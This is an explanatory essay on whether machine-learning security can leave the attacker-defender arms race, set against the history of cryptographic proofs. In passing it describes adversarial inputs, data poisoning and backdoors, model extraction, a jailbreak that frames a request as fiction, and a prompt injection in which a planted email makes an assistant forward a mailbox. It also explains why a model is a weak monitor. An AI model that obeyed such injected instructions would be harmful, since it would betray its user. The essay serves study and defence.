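# Can formal, openly designed security end the arms race between attackers and defenders in machine learning?

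## What is the arms race, and what would count as leaving it?

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. It is used to build spam filters, fraud detectors, image recognisers and chatbots, and some people have an interest in making these systems fail. Researchers publish defences, other researchers break them, and new defences follow. An arms race is a cycle of this kind with no settled end. The keynote speaker at a USENIX (2018) workshop on attack techniques wrote that the history of computing "includes a long series of arms races". Many researchers expect machine learning to stay in one. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, raised the possibility that it could get out, since learning systems, like ciphers, are largely mathematical.

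### How a model learns, and how people attack it

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. One example, from the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), is a detector of malicious software. Developers collect programs, label each one malicious or harmless, and run them through the function, whose first answers are little better than guesses. A training algorithm measures the error, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers test the model on labelled programs that were not used in training. If it does well, they freeze the parameters and put it to use. Language models are trained in much the same way, except that the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. Further training gets the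 model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

All this assumes that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble the ones it learned from. Papernot imagines an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If it receives the records of a patient whose only condition is nearsightedness, it must still pick one of the three. High accuracy in testing doesn't protect a model against attackers, because accuracy is an average and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model could score 100% and still be wrong on a great many inputs that almost never turn up by chance.

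Some attacks alter the input. Training a model involves calculating how the error changes with each parameter. An attacker can calculate how the error changes with each part of the input, then alter the input slightly to increase the error. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes a video, shown by the computer scientist Bo Li, in which a car approaches a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it. The object detector mistook the sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign until the car was very close.

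Poisoning happens earlier, during training. If a mail service retrains its spam filter on users' reports, each user slightly influences what the filter learns, and a spammer with enough accounts can get spam into the inbox by marking it as legitimate. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger.

Extraction attacks copy a model or reveal information about its training data. A competitor can train a close copy of a model by sending it many inputs and recording the answers, without seeing the original. If a clinic's model makes noticeably more confident predictions on one person's record than on similar records, that record was probably in the training set, and the person was probably a patient.

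Language models have brought jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as dialogue for a novel. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, one message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. Prompt injection fits a category that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described long before such assistants existed. His *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000) listed bad instructions to "good but gullible programs" among the main forms of vulnerability.

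Which of these attacks matter depends on who the attacker is. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and a claim of security means little without one. Papernot and colleagues compare two attackers of a system that watches a network for intruders: an insider who can read the model, and an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic. A defence that stops the eavesdropper may do nothing against the insider. Researchers call access to a model's internals white-box access, and the ability only to send inputs and read outputs black-box access. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, stress that a threat model also lets people see what a system does not protect them against.

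### Locks, police and the price of security

Nearly every computer system in service has weaknesses, and Lampson's explanation is mostly economic. His 2004 revision, published under the same title, keeps the core of this account. He starts with houses and shops, most of which are easy to break into. People accept this because security in the physical world depends on value, locks and punishment. A burglar weighs the value of the loot against the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Locks keep out casual intruders, and police deal with the others. Near-perfect defences exist, such as safe deposit boxes, but they are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace.

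For everything else, the owner weighs the price of protection against the risk, meaning what a recovery would cost multiplied by the chance of needing one. (At one point Lampson compares the risk with the cost of recovering instead. That must be a slip, since the risk can never be the larger of the two.)

Suppose an online shop uses a model to approve refund claims, and each year there is a 5% chance of a successful attack that would cost $200,000 to put right. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. A defence that halves the chance saves $5,000 a year, so the shop is right not to buy it at a price of $30,000. Then someone releases a free tool for fooling such models, and the chance rises to 40%. Halving it now saves $40,000, so the shop buys the defence. A year later, attackers have learned to get around it, and it only reduces the chance from 40% to 35%. It now saves $10,000, which is less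 than its price, so the shop has to reconsider. The fraudster makes a similar calculation. If a false claim brings in $2,000 and punishment would cost $50,000, a 5% chance of getting caught makes the expected punishment $2,500, so the fraud isn't worth attempting. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected punishment falls to $500 and the fraud becomes profitable.

Neither version of Lampson's paper uses the phrase "arms race". The closest he comes is a remark in the 2004 version that virus attacks had increased and that people had become more willing to buy firewalls and install patches. He mainly describes something closer to a truce at a low level of security, with little damage and therefore little spending. In many places, Lampson notes, people don't bother to lock their houses, and those places are insecure but have no arms race.

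Papernot adds the arms race to Lampson's account, observing that the weighing of costs never ends and asking whether machine learning could reduce "the need for this periodical reevaluation of protection and recovery costs". That is a fair step, but it assumes that the probabilities change because attackers are working to change them, which is not part of Lampson's arithmetic. If the shop's risk had jumped because it opened in a rougher market, it would have had to redo its sums without being in a race with anyone.

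That premise is easy to accept for models on the internet. In Lampson's account, security depends mostly on punishment. Punishment is weak online because anyone can send inputs, and services often make little effort to check who is sending them, as Papernot notes. Defenders therefore have to rely on locks.

Lampson also warned against Papernot's hope eighteen years before Papernot expressed it. He argued that secure systems are complicated, and hence imperfect, and that security gets in the way of other things people want. In his view, people forget this when they assume that the rest of computer security can be nearly perfect because cryptography can be. Anyone who says that machine learning can follow cryptography has to answer both objections.

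### The design and the key

Cryptographers had to decide early on what to assume about the enemy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

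Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and devices, and expressly not that of the key. His reason was practical, since an army that relies on a secret codebook has to give it to many officers and may lose it in any engagement one of them fights in. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued, much as Lampson might have, for a cipher that was just good enough. Orders in wartime matter for three or four hours, they said, so a cipher that takes that long to break will do. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A break therefore does much more harm than exposing the first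 message alone.

Kerckhoffs' principle, as people now use the term, holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a short, replaceable key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget that the key must be replaceable. This requirement matters for machine learning because a company can keep a model's parameters secret but can't replace them without training the model again, so they make a poor key.

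Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built the same assumption into his mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* supposes that the enemy "knows the system being used". Shannon defends this as pessimistic, hence safe, and as realistic in the long run, because enemies do find systems out. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975. Their principles for protecting information include "open design", which the slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give as "The design should not be secret." Hiding a design can still slow an attacker down, as Hall and colleagues concede, but it is a mistake to rely on it.

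### Who moves first

Shannon likened the assumption to game theory, where one supposes that the opponent "finds out" the strategy of play. That makes the order of moves important. Imagine a defender with two possible defences and an attacker with two possible attacks, where the figures give the share of attempts that the defender stops:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 20% |
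| Defence B | 30% | 80% |

If the defender has to choose first and in public, the attacker picks whichever attack works better against that choice. Defence A then stops 20% of attacks and defence B stops 30%, so the defender can do no better than 30%. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender can always stop at least 80%. Only the order differs between the two cases. A defender who tests defence A on attack 1 alone will report 90%, but an attacker who reads the report can switch to attack 2 and cut that to 20%. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and it is the kind that matters when judging a defence.

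A secret key reduces the disadvantage of going first. The defender can announce both defences, then privately toss a coin before each attempt to decide which one to use. Attack 1 now fails 60% of the time and attack 2 fails 50% of the time, regardless of what the attacker has read about the defences. The design is public, and the defender still moves last. A cipher works the same way, with far more than two options. Shannon observes that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, but also that having many keys is not enough. For example, replacing each letter of the alphabet with another gives 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, yet about 30 letters of intercepted English are usually enough to determine the message.

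In machine learning, sometimes the defender moves first and sometimes the attacker does. A company can watermark its model to help it recognise stolen copies, by training the model to give an odd answer to a trigger that only the company knows. This is technically the same as a backdoor, but the company has to plant a watermark before a thief tries to remove it, whereas an attacker has to plant a backdoor before the defender tries to remove it. Papernot wrote in 2018 that removing such planted behaviour was often easier than planting it robustly, so thieves had the advantage over watermarks and defenders had it over backdoors.

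### What leaving the race could mean

In the strictest sense, a defender leaves the race by proving a guarantee against every attacker in a stated class. The attacker then gains nothing by moving after the defender, because the proof already covers every attack in that class, including those nobody has thought of. The value of the guarantee depends on how the class is defined. For example, a proof about small changes to an image doesn't cover an attacker who makes a large change, or who breaks into the server and replaces the model.

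A defender can also win by making attacks cost more than they bring in, if that advantage lasts. Thieves can in principle break into a bank vault, and attackers can in principle break a cipher that is, in Kerckhoffs's words, "materially, if not mathematically" unbreakable. If each attempt on the shop's refund model cost the fraudster $5,000 and brought in $2,000, the attempts would stop, even without a proof that the model was secure. The defender has to make even the cheapest attack unprofitable. Papernot gives the example of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Making them harder for machines achieves little when attackers can hire people to solve them for very little. If cheaper computers or better tools later make attacks profitable again, the arms race has only paused.

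The race could also continue, but with fewer things to attack and defend. Modern cryptographers often prove that anyone who breaks a system could also solve one particular mathematical problem, which they believe to be hard. Attackers who stay within the terms of the proof have only that problem to work on, so it is the one defenders have to watch. If the belief that it is hard, called the hardness assumption, turned out to be false, everything built on it would fail together. Engineers do something similar when they shrink the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. In Lampson's example, an office's only rule is that its machines may reach the web and no other internet service, so its trusted computing base is just the firewall.

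## Why might machine learning be able to leave the arms race?

Papernot presented his argument in a keynote talk in October 2018, and again at the National Academies workshop where Bo Li showed the altered stop sign. He sounded more confident at the workshop. In the written keynote, Papernot asks whether learning systems are easier to specify than ordinary software, and leaves the question open. At the workshop, according to the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, he took the optimistic view that they are different enough for a systematic approach to their security. His reasoning has four premises:

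1. Cryptography advanced once researchers had formally defined the contest between attacker and defender.
2. They could define it because cryptographic systems are mostly mathematical.
3. Much of machine learning is mathematical too.
4. Its security goals may therefore be easier to specify than those of ordinary software.

With an exact goal, designers could try to prove that a system meets it, instead of waiting for the next attack to find out.

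### What a definition did for cryptography

Before cryptographers had such definitions, they supported a new algorithm with plausible arguments and trusted it until someone broke it, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026). Later cryptographers began with a security game, a formal contest with exact rules for what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. In one standard game, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the defender tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the attacker guesses which it was from the encrypted text. The cipher is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than a blind guess, which is right half the time. Cryptographers support this claim with a reduction, a proof that an attacker who could win the game could also solve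 a hard mathematical problem. Papernot's example is TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Its version 1.3 benefited from this kind of analysis.

The keynote claims that cryptography made a lot of progress after someone formally defined the contest between attacker and defender. According to the workshop account, Papernot said that it made no progress until then. That is too strong, since Kerckhoffs's requirements of 1883 were progress without any formal game.

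Being mathematical may not be what sets ciphers and models apart from other software, since an ordinary program also has an exact meaning. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that engineers routinely use formal proof in designing circuits, and that in most such work they know the system precisely. The comparison between ciphers and models makes more sense if it is about uniformity, because a model repeats a few simple operations millions of times, whereas an operating system is full of special cases.

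Even so, developers can describe a system exactly without defining its goal exactly. For example, they can write down every multiplication in a spam filter without defining spam. Cryptographers never had this problem because the encryption game doesn't depend on what the messages mean.

### Complexity and usefulness

Lampson objected that secure systems are complicated and that security interferes with other things people want. Papernot replies to both objections by drawing on his work on privacy.

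He observes that combining several models can make a system more secure, while running several versions of an operating system on one network usually just adds complexity. His example is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Suppose a hospital divides its patients' records among 250 models, called teachers, so that each record goes to only one of them. The teachers vote on whether a new patient is at risk of diabetes. Any one record can change at most one vote, so if the vote is 240 to 10, removing a record can't change the winner. But if it is 126 to 124, one changed vote produces a tie, and the outcome could reveal something about the person whose record changed that vote. PATE therefore adds random noise to the counts before announcing the winner.

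This works because the teachers learn from different records. But an altered input reaches all of them at once, and Papernot notes elsewhere in the keynote that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Combining models can also create weaknesses. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model would fail to stop an invalid input, and the next would act on the result. They still recommend using models to check each other, but their experience suggests that Papernot's point holds better for privacy than for security in general.

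Papernot answers the other objection by arguing that security should serve the aims of learning, above all generalisation (doing well on new inputs). In later work on PATE, he and his colleagues released an answer only when the teacher models agreed strongly. This improved both accuracy and privacy, since an answer that most teachers reach independently is more likely to be right and less likely to depend on one person's record. Papernot expects people to adopt protections more readily if they also improve the model.

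Privacy may be easier to combine with good performance than other protections are, because a model that relies on no single record has to learn patterns that many records share. At the same workshop, however, the computer scientist Zico Kolter reported that training large networks to be provably resistant to altered inputs made them perform worse.

Privacy already has a formal definition, differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation outputs. It assumes nothing about the attacker, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Papernot wants a definition of security that does the same.

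### Ten principles from 1975

In the meantime, designers have the principles of Saltzer and Schroeder. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of course slides, reproduces their text. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that they offered the principles because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws, partly because the requirement is negative, in that a system must prevent every unauthorised action.

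Papernot describes the principles as written largely in the context of cryptography research. However, Smith (2012) traces them to Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. They are therefore a good way to compare machine learning with ordinary software. Smith also notes that the original list had eight principles, plus two that Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied only "imperfectly" to computers: work factor and compromise recording. Papernot applies all ten. Six of them need only a brief description:

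| Principle | Meaning | An application to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protections small and simple | Training a model on altered inputs, if done carefully, can work better than more elaborate defences |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one | Clients train on their own data and send in only their changes to the model |
| Least privilege | Give programs and users only the access they need | The system loses access to the training data once training is over |
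| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Data from the internet goes through checks for poisoning that data from a trusted source can skip |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protections easy to use | The system explains an answer by showing similar training examples |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable records of break-ins | The operator logs queries that closely match training records, since a burst of them may mean that someone is trying to find out whose data the model learned from |

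The other four show more clearly where the comparison with ordinary software works and where it breaks down.

**Open design.** Papernot argues that hiding a model does little to help the defender. An insider can leak it, or an attacker can extract it from a device. An attacker who can only send queries can extract a copy, prepare attacks on it and use them on the original. Evtimov and colleagues see more value in secrecy, noting that publishing a model's parameters enables strictly stronger attacks because attackers without them generally need many more queries. They also note that the designers they observed preferred to keep their systems obscure. Open design also requires a secret key, and Papernot doesn't identify anything in a classifier that could serve as one.

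The principle of **fail-safe defaults** is that access should depend on permission, so that a mistake tends to shut people out, which they soon notice, instead of letting them in. For a model, this could mean giving no answer when its confidence is low, though attackers can alter an input to raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. During training, the defender could test each new batch of data by training a candidate model on it and discarding both if performance changes too much. If a poisoned batch would reduce a spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 90%, for example, the defender would discard it. But because each candidate is compared with the current model, an attacker who lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points per batch can reach 90% in 40 batches. Papernot acknowledges that attackers can adapt this way, and says that the check at least forces them to go slowly.

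Under the work factor principle, a designer compares the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of possible keys, so ten extra bits multiply the work of trying them all by 1,024, with little extra work for the defender. No such calculation exists for fooling a model. Papernot complains that most research on altered inputs had stopped considering the attacker's effort, probably because it concentrated on images, which anyone can alter almost instantly. Attacks can take more work in practice. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. They suggest locking out users who send several bad inputs.

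**Complete mediation** requires a check on every access to every object and a reliable way to identify who is asking. Operating systems do this with a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy before it happens. Papernot imagines putting one in front of a model to reject altered inputs and queries that are part of an attempt to copy the model. But many services don't know who their users are, so the monitor would have to judge the inputs and outputs themselves, which is difficult when nobody can define a valid input. One of Papernot's prototypes, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, finds the training examples that each layer of the network represents most similarly to the new input, and trusts the answer only if their labels agree.

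Researchers now apply the same principles to AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers on a person's behalf. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls for this, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) matches real attacks with the principles they violated. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model makes a poor reference monitor. If a model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore look for protection in deterministic software outside the model. This counts against Papernot's hope that models would be easier to secure than ordinary software.

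### The call for verification, and what is missing

In 2018 Ian Goodfellow, Patrick McDaniel and Papernot also called for tools to verify models, as a way to end the arms race. Testers who find 50 inputs that fool a model know only that at least 50 exist. Defenders need an upper limit, which only verification can establish. The three researchers were unsure whether attackers would have a permanent advantage, because predicting the right answer for new inputs is inherently difficult, or whether defenders would have one for a broad set of problems. The verification tools of the time could prove that a model's answer stayed the same for all small changes to one particular input, but not for every change an attacker might think of, or for inputs the defender had not yet seen.

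Methods for checking ordinary programs don't transfer easily to machine learning. Testers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run. A single prediction runs nearly every line of a model's code, so testers can reach almost 100% with one input while finding out very little about what the model has learned.

Papernot calls his proposal a conjecture, and his main caveat is about generalisation. Researchers lack precise bounds on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data, so a guarantee about the training data may not extend beyond it. Even a precise bound would not normally cover inputs an attacker has chosen.

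He also has no language for stating the policy unambiguously. Informally, he wants a system with a correct implementation that solves its task on all valid inputs and does nothing else, which would rule out backdoors. At the workshop he added that machine learning differs from cryptography in having many fields of application. The encryption game works for any message, but machine learning researchers may need a new definition for each field. For example, a vision model's robustness to small pixel changes might have no counterpart in malware detection.

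### A cipher is designed, but data is not

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) holds that the arms race "will always exist" because each new approach by one side provokes a reaction from the other. This describes the past fairly, but it doesn't rule out a proof that covers those reactions in advance.

Seshia and colleagues raise a more serious objection. To verify a system, engineers need a model of it, a model of its environment and the property they want to prove. Seshia and colleagues consider that property hard to specify for the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects, and perhaps impossible to specify for tasks that resemble the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

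Developers often use machine learning because they can't write the rule themselves, so they use examples instead. Papernot also recognises this. Anyone can define the set of all possible images by the range of values a pixel can take, but nobody has defined the much smaller set of natural images, and finding it is part of the reason for using machine learning. Cryptographers, by contrast, can choose their inputs. They can design a cipher to accept every 128-bit string, and each encrypted string then has exactly one correct decryption.

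Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. A rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from any object is easy to state and doesn't mention the learned component. This helps, but the car still relies on its sensors to measure that distance, and an attacker may be able to fool them.

Villa and colleagues tried to give AI systems the security games that Papernot had hoped for, and ran into the same difficulty. They concede that for systems with many purposes "neither correctness nor usefulness can be algorithmically defined". For example, an assistant asked about the next meeting could truthfully answer that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Their formal game therefore includes a yes-or-no test of whether an answer is acceptable, but they leave others to supply the test, so the goal is still undefined.

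Each of Papernot's premises could be wrong on its own, and different evidence bears on each:

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| A formal definition let cryptography advance | How far did cryptography leave its own arms race? Did defences in machine learning fail for lack of such a definition? |
| Being mathematical made the definition possible | Can a model, like a cipher, stay secure when attackers know its design? |
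| Much of machine learning is mathematical too | Can anyone prove that a model resists altered inputs? Does the mathematics also show that some defences are impossible? |
| Its security goals may be easier to specify than those of ordinary software | Does the success of differential privacy extend to other goals? Can anyone write down what a language model should do? Is it easier to specify the software around a model, and what can defenders do without a guarantee? |

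## How far did cryptography leave its own arms race?

Cryptography had its own arms race for centuries. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, dates from the sixteenth century, and people long thought it was unbreakable. In 1863 a Prussian officer, Friedrich Kasiski, published a general way to break it, using repeated fragments of the encrypted text to find the keyword's length.

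One encryption method, the one-time pad, did escape the arms race. Shannon proved in 1949 that a random key as long as the message, used only once, gives perfect secrecy, which means the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length, however much computing power the attacker has. But the sender and receiver must first share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send, so hardly anyone can use it.

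In the 1970s cryptographers invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an early system of this kind in 1978. To break it, an attacker apparently had to solve the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a given list that add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But Merkle and Hellman started from easy lists, in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and then disguised them. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a way to turn a disguised list back into an easy one, so an attacker could decrypt messages without solving the general knapsack problem.

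### A definition of secrecy

In the same year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed an exact definition of what encryption should achieve. Under their definition, called semantic security, an attacker with feasible computing power learns nothing from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it. This rules out even partial leaks, so a cipher that hides the amount of a bank transfer but reveals whether it is above $10,000 does not meet the definition.

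Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent security game, in which an attacker picks two messages, the defender encrypts one of them, and the attacker guesses which. In the public-key version, the defender first generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, so the attacker can encrypt anything before and after choosing the two messages.

The attacker's advantage is the amount by which the chance of a correct guess exceeds one half. An attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.25. (Some textbooks double this figure so that the maximum is 1.) The system is secure if every feasible attacker's advantage is negligible, which means that as the key length *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on for every power of *n*.

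This definition rules out every deterministic public-key system, meaning one in which a given message always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a voter uses such a system to send a ballot that says either "yes" or "no". The attacker encrypts both words with the public key and checks which result matches the ballot. This wins the game every time, no matter how hard the underlying mathematics is. RSA, which SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) calls the first fully practical public-key algorithm, is deterministic in the form its inventors published in 1978. A secure system has to add randomness, so that each message has a huge number of possible encrypted forms.

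Goldwasser and Micali's system encrypts one bit at a time. In a simple version, the public key is a number *N*, the product of two suitable secret primes. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. To encrypt a 1, the sender also subtracts that remainder from *N*. With the toy primes 7 and 11, *N* is 77. If the random number is 3, a 0 becomes 9 and a 1 becomes 68. If it is 2, they become 4 and 73. The recipient, who knows the primes, divides the encrypted number by 7. Only an encrypted 0 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, so 9 (remainder 2) is a 0 and 68 (remainder 5) is a 1. When the primes are large, nobody has published a fast way to tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s without knowing the primes.

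### What a reduction proves

Suppose a program wins the game against this system 60% of the time. Anyone could then use it to tell the two kinds of number apart. They would multiply the number in question by a random square and toss a coin. On heads, they would subtract the result from *N*, which changes its kind. The program would receive what looks like an ordinary encrypted bit and would identify it correctly 60% of the time. Reversing its answer whenever the coin came up heads gives a guess about the original number that is also right 60% of the time. After 1,000 rounds with fresh random numbers, the majority answer would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

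This is a reduction, which Merkle and Hellman lacked. It applies to every program that wins the game, but it doesn't prove that telling the numbers apart is hard. Cryptographers make that hardness assumption because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method. Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that, for public-key cryptography in general, how hard the underlying problem is "remains an open question".

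A proof also depends on what the game lets the attacker do. In the game above, the attacker never sees anything decrypted. Real attackers can often send altered messages to a server and watch how it responds, so by 1991 cryptographers had defined a stronger game, in which the attacker can ask for the decryption of any text except the one they have to guess. An attacker can beat Goldwasser and Micali's system in this game by subtracting the encrypted bit from *N*, asking for the decryption of the result, and reversing the answer.

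### From SSL to TLS 1.3

Attacks on the web soon showed the need for the stronger game. In 1995 the browser company Netscape released SSL 2, a protocol for encrypting web traffic. It didn't protect the negotiation in which the browser and server agree on a cipher, so an attacker on the network could delete all the strong ciphers from the browser's list. SSL 3 followed within two years. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a way to exploit servers' error messages. A server would decrypt whatever it received and report an error if the result had the wrong format. Each response revealed a little about the decrypted text, and about a million altered messages were enough to recover the secret that protected a recorded session. The stronger game covers such attacks, but SSL's designers had chosen a format without a proof of security in that game.

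The protocol became TLS in 1999, and the cycle of attacks and patches continued. Many attacks exploited old features that servers had kept for compatibility. FREAK and Logjam, both from 2015, forced connections to use deliberately weak keys, a relic of American export rules from the 1990s. In 2016 DROWN used servers that still accepted SSL 2 to decrypt traffic sent under newer versions.

In 2016, Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe called this process "design-release-break-patch" and contrasted it with the "design-break-fix-release" process used for TLS 1.3. Engineers worked on TLS 1.3 from 2014 to 2018, while researchers tried to prove successive drafts secure or find attacks on them. For example, Cas Cremers and colleagues analysed the tenth draft with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. They found that a proposed feature for identifying users later in a connection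 would have let an attacker impersonate a user. The engineers fixed this before releasing the standard. They also removed the RSA mode that Bleichenbacher had attacked, and several older kinds of encryption that had caused trouble.

Some problems remained. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that when two machines share a key in advance and can each act as either client or server, an attacker can send one machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but records a connection to the other machine. The existing proofs hadn't covered this arrangement, but it is unusual, and the attack does far less damage than those on SSL.

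Papernot's example of TLS 1.3 therefore supports the first premise, but it also shows that the process was slow. Cryptographers had a definition of secure encryption 13 years before SSL 2, and it took until 23 years after SSL 2 to produce a version of the protocol whose designers worked with the people trying to prove it secure.

### What the proofs missed

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that SSL's way of combining encryption with a check for tampering was secure for the kinds of encryption SSL used. His proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed block size. A year later, Serge Vaudenay showed that if a server reveals whether the padding is valid, an attacker can use its responses to decrypt messages. Engineers responded by making the error messages identical. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues published a proof that included padding and assumed that attackers couldn't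 tell one error from another. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan told the errors apart by timing, because servers took very slightly longer to reject some messages than others.

Programming errors can also make a system insecure despite a proof of security. Heartbleed, which researchers found in 2014, was a bug in the code of a widely used TLS library, not a flaw in the protocol's mathematics. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key.

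Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that the phrase "provable security" leads people to expect too much, partly because proofs can be wrong. OAEP, a way of adding randomness to RSA, had been in standards for years when Victor Shoup found a gap in its proof in 2001. Other researchers repaired the proof, but with a weaker guarantee.

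Koblitz and Menezes also objected to loose reductions. Suppose the fastest known way to solve a problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a reduction turns any attack on a cipher into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as many steps as the attack. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a well-funded attacker can carry out that many. Longer keys could make up for this, but Koblitz and Menezes complained that designers seldom used them.

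Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a defence of rigorous analysis. In 2007 Ivan Damgård argued more mildly that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstood what a proof meant for real systems. Much of the dispute is about how people advertise proofs. A cipher with a loose or mistaken proof is usually no worse than the same cipher without one. The exception is when designers remove a safeguard because a proof seems to make it unnecessary, as Krawczyk did in 2005 with the HMQV protocol. He dropped a check on incoming keys, and Menezes then found an error in the proof and attacks that the check would have stopped.

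### When an assumption fails

If anyone builds a large quantum computer, it will break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore ran an open competition for replacements. One candidate, SIKE, relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of path between elliptic curves, and its keys were unusually short. NIST advanced it to another round in July 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that used a theorem from 1997 and recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

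SIKE's reduction was still correct, but the problem it reduced to was easy, because SIKE published extra information about the secret path that let an attacker find it. The open competition exposed this before SIKE became a standard. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

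In 2024 NIST published standards including ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save time and space, they use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra patterns and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

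A method like this can still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 100 × (log₂ *n*)² steps. At size 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁴⁰⁰. At size 65,536, the new attack is faster, taking 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, but no one could carry out either of them.

Anthropic's algorithm is in a similar position, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation to break the NIST standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰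 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size, while the new algorithm's improvement appears as each component gets larger. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but leaves open whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

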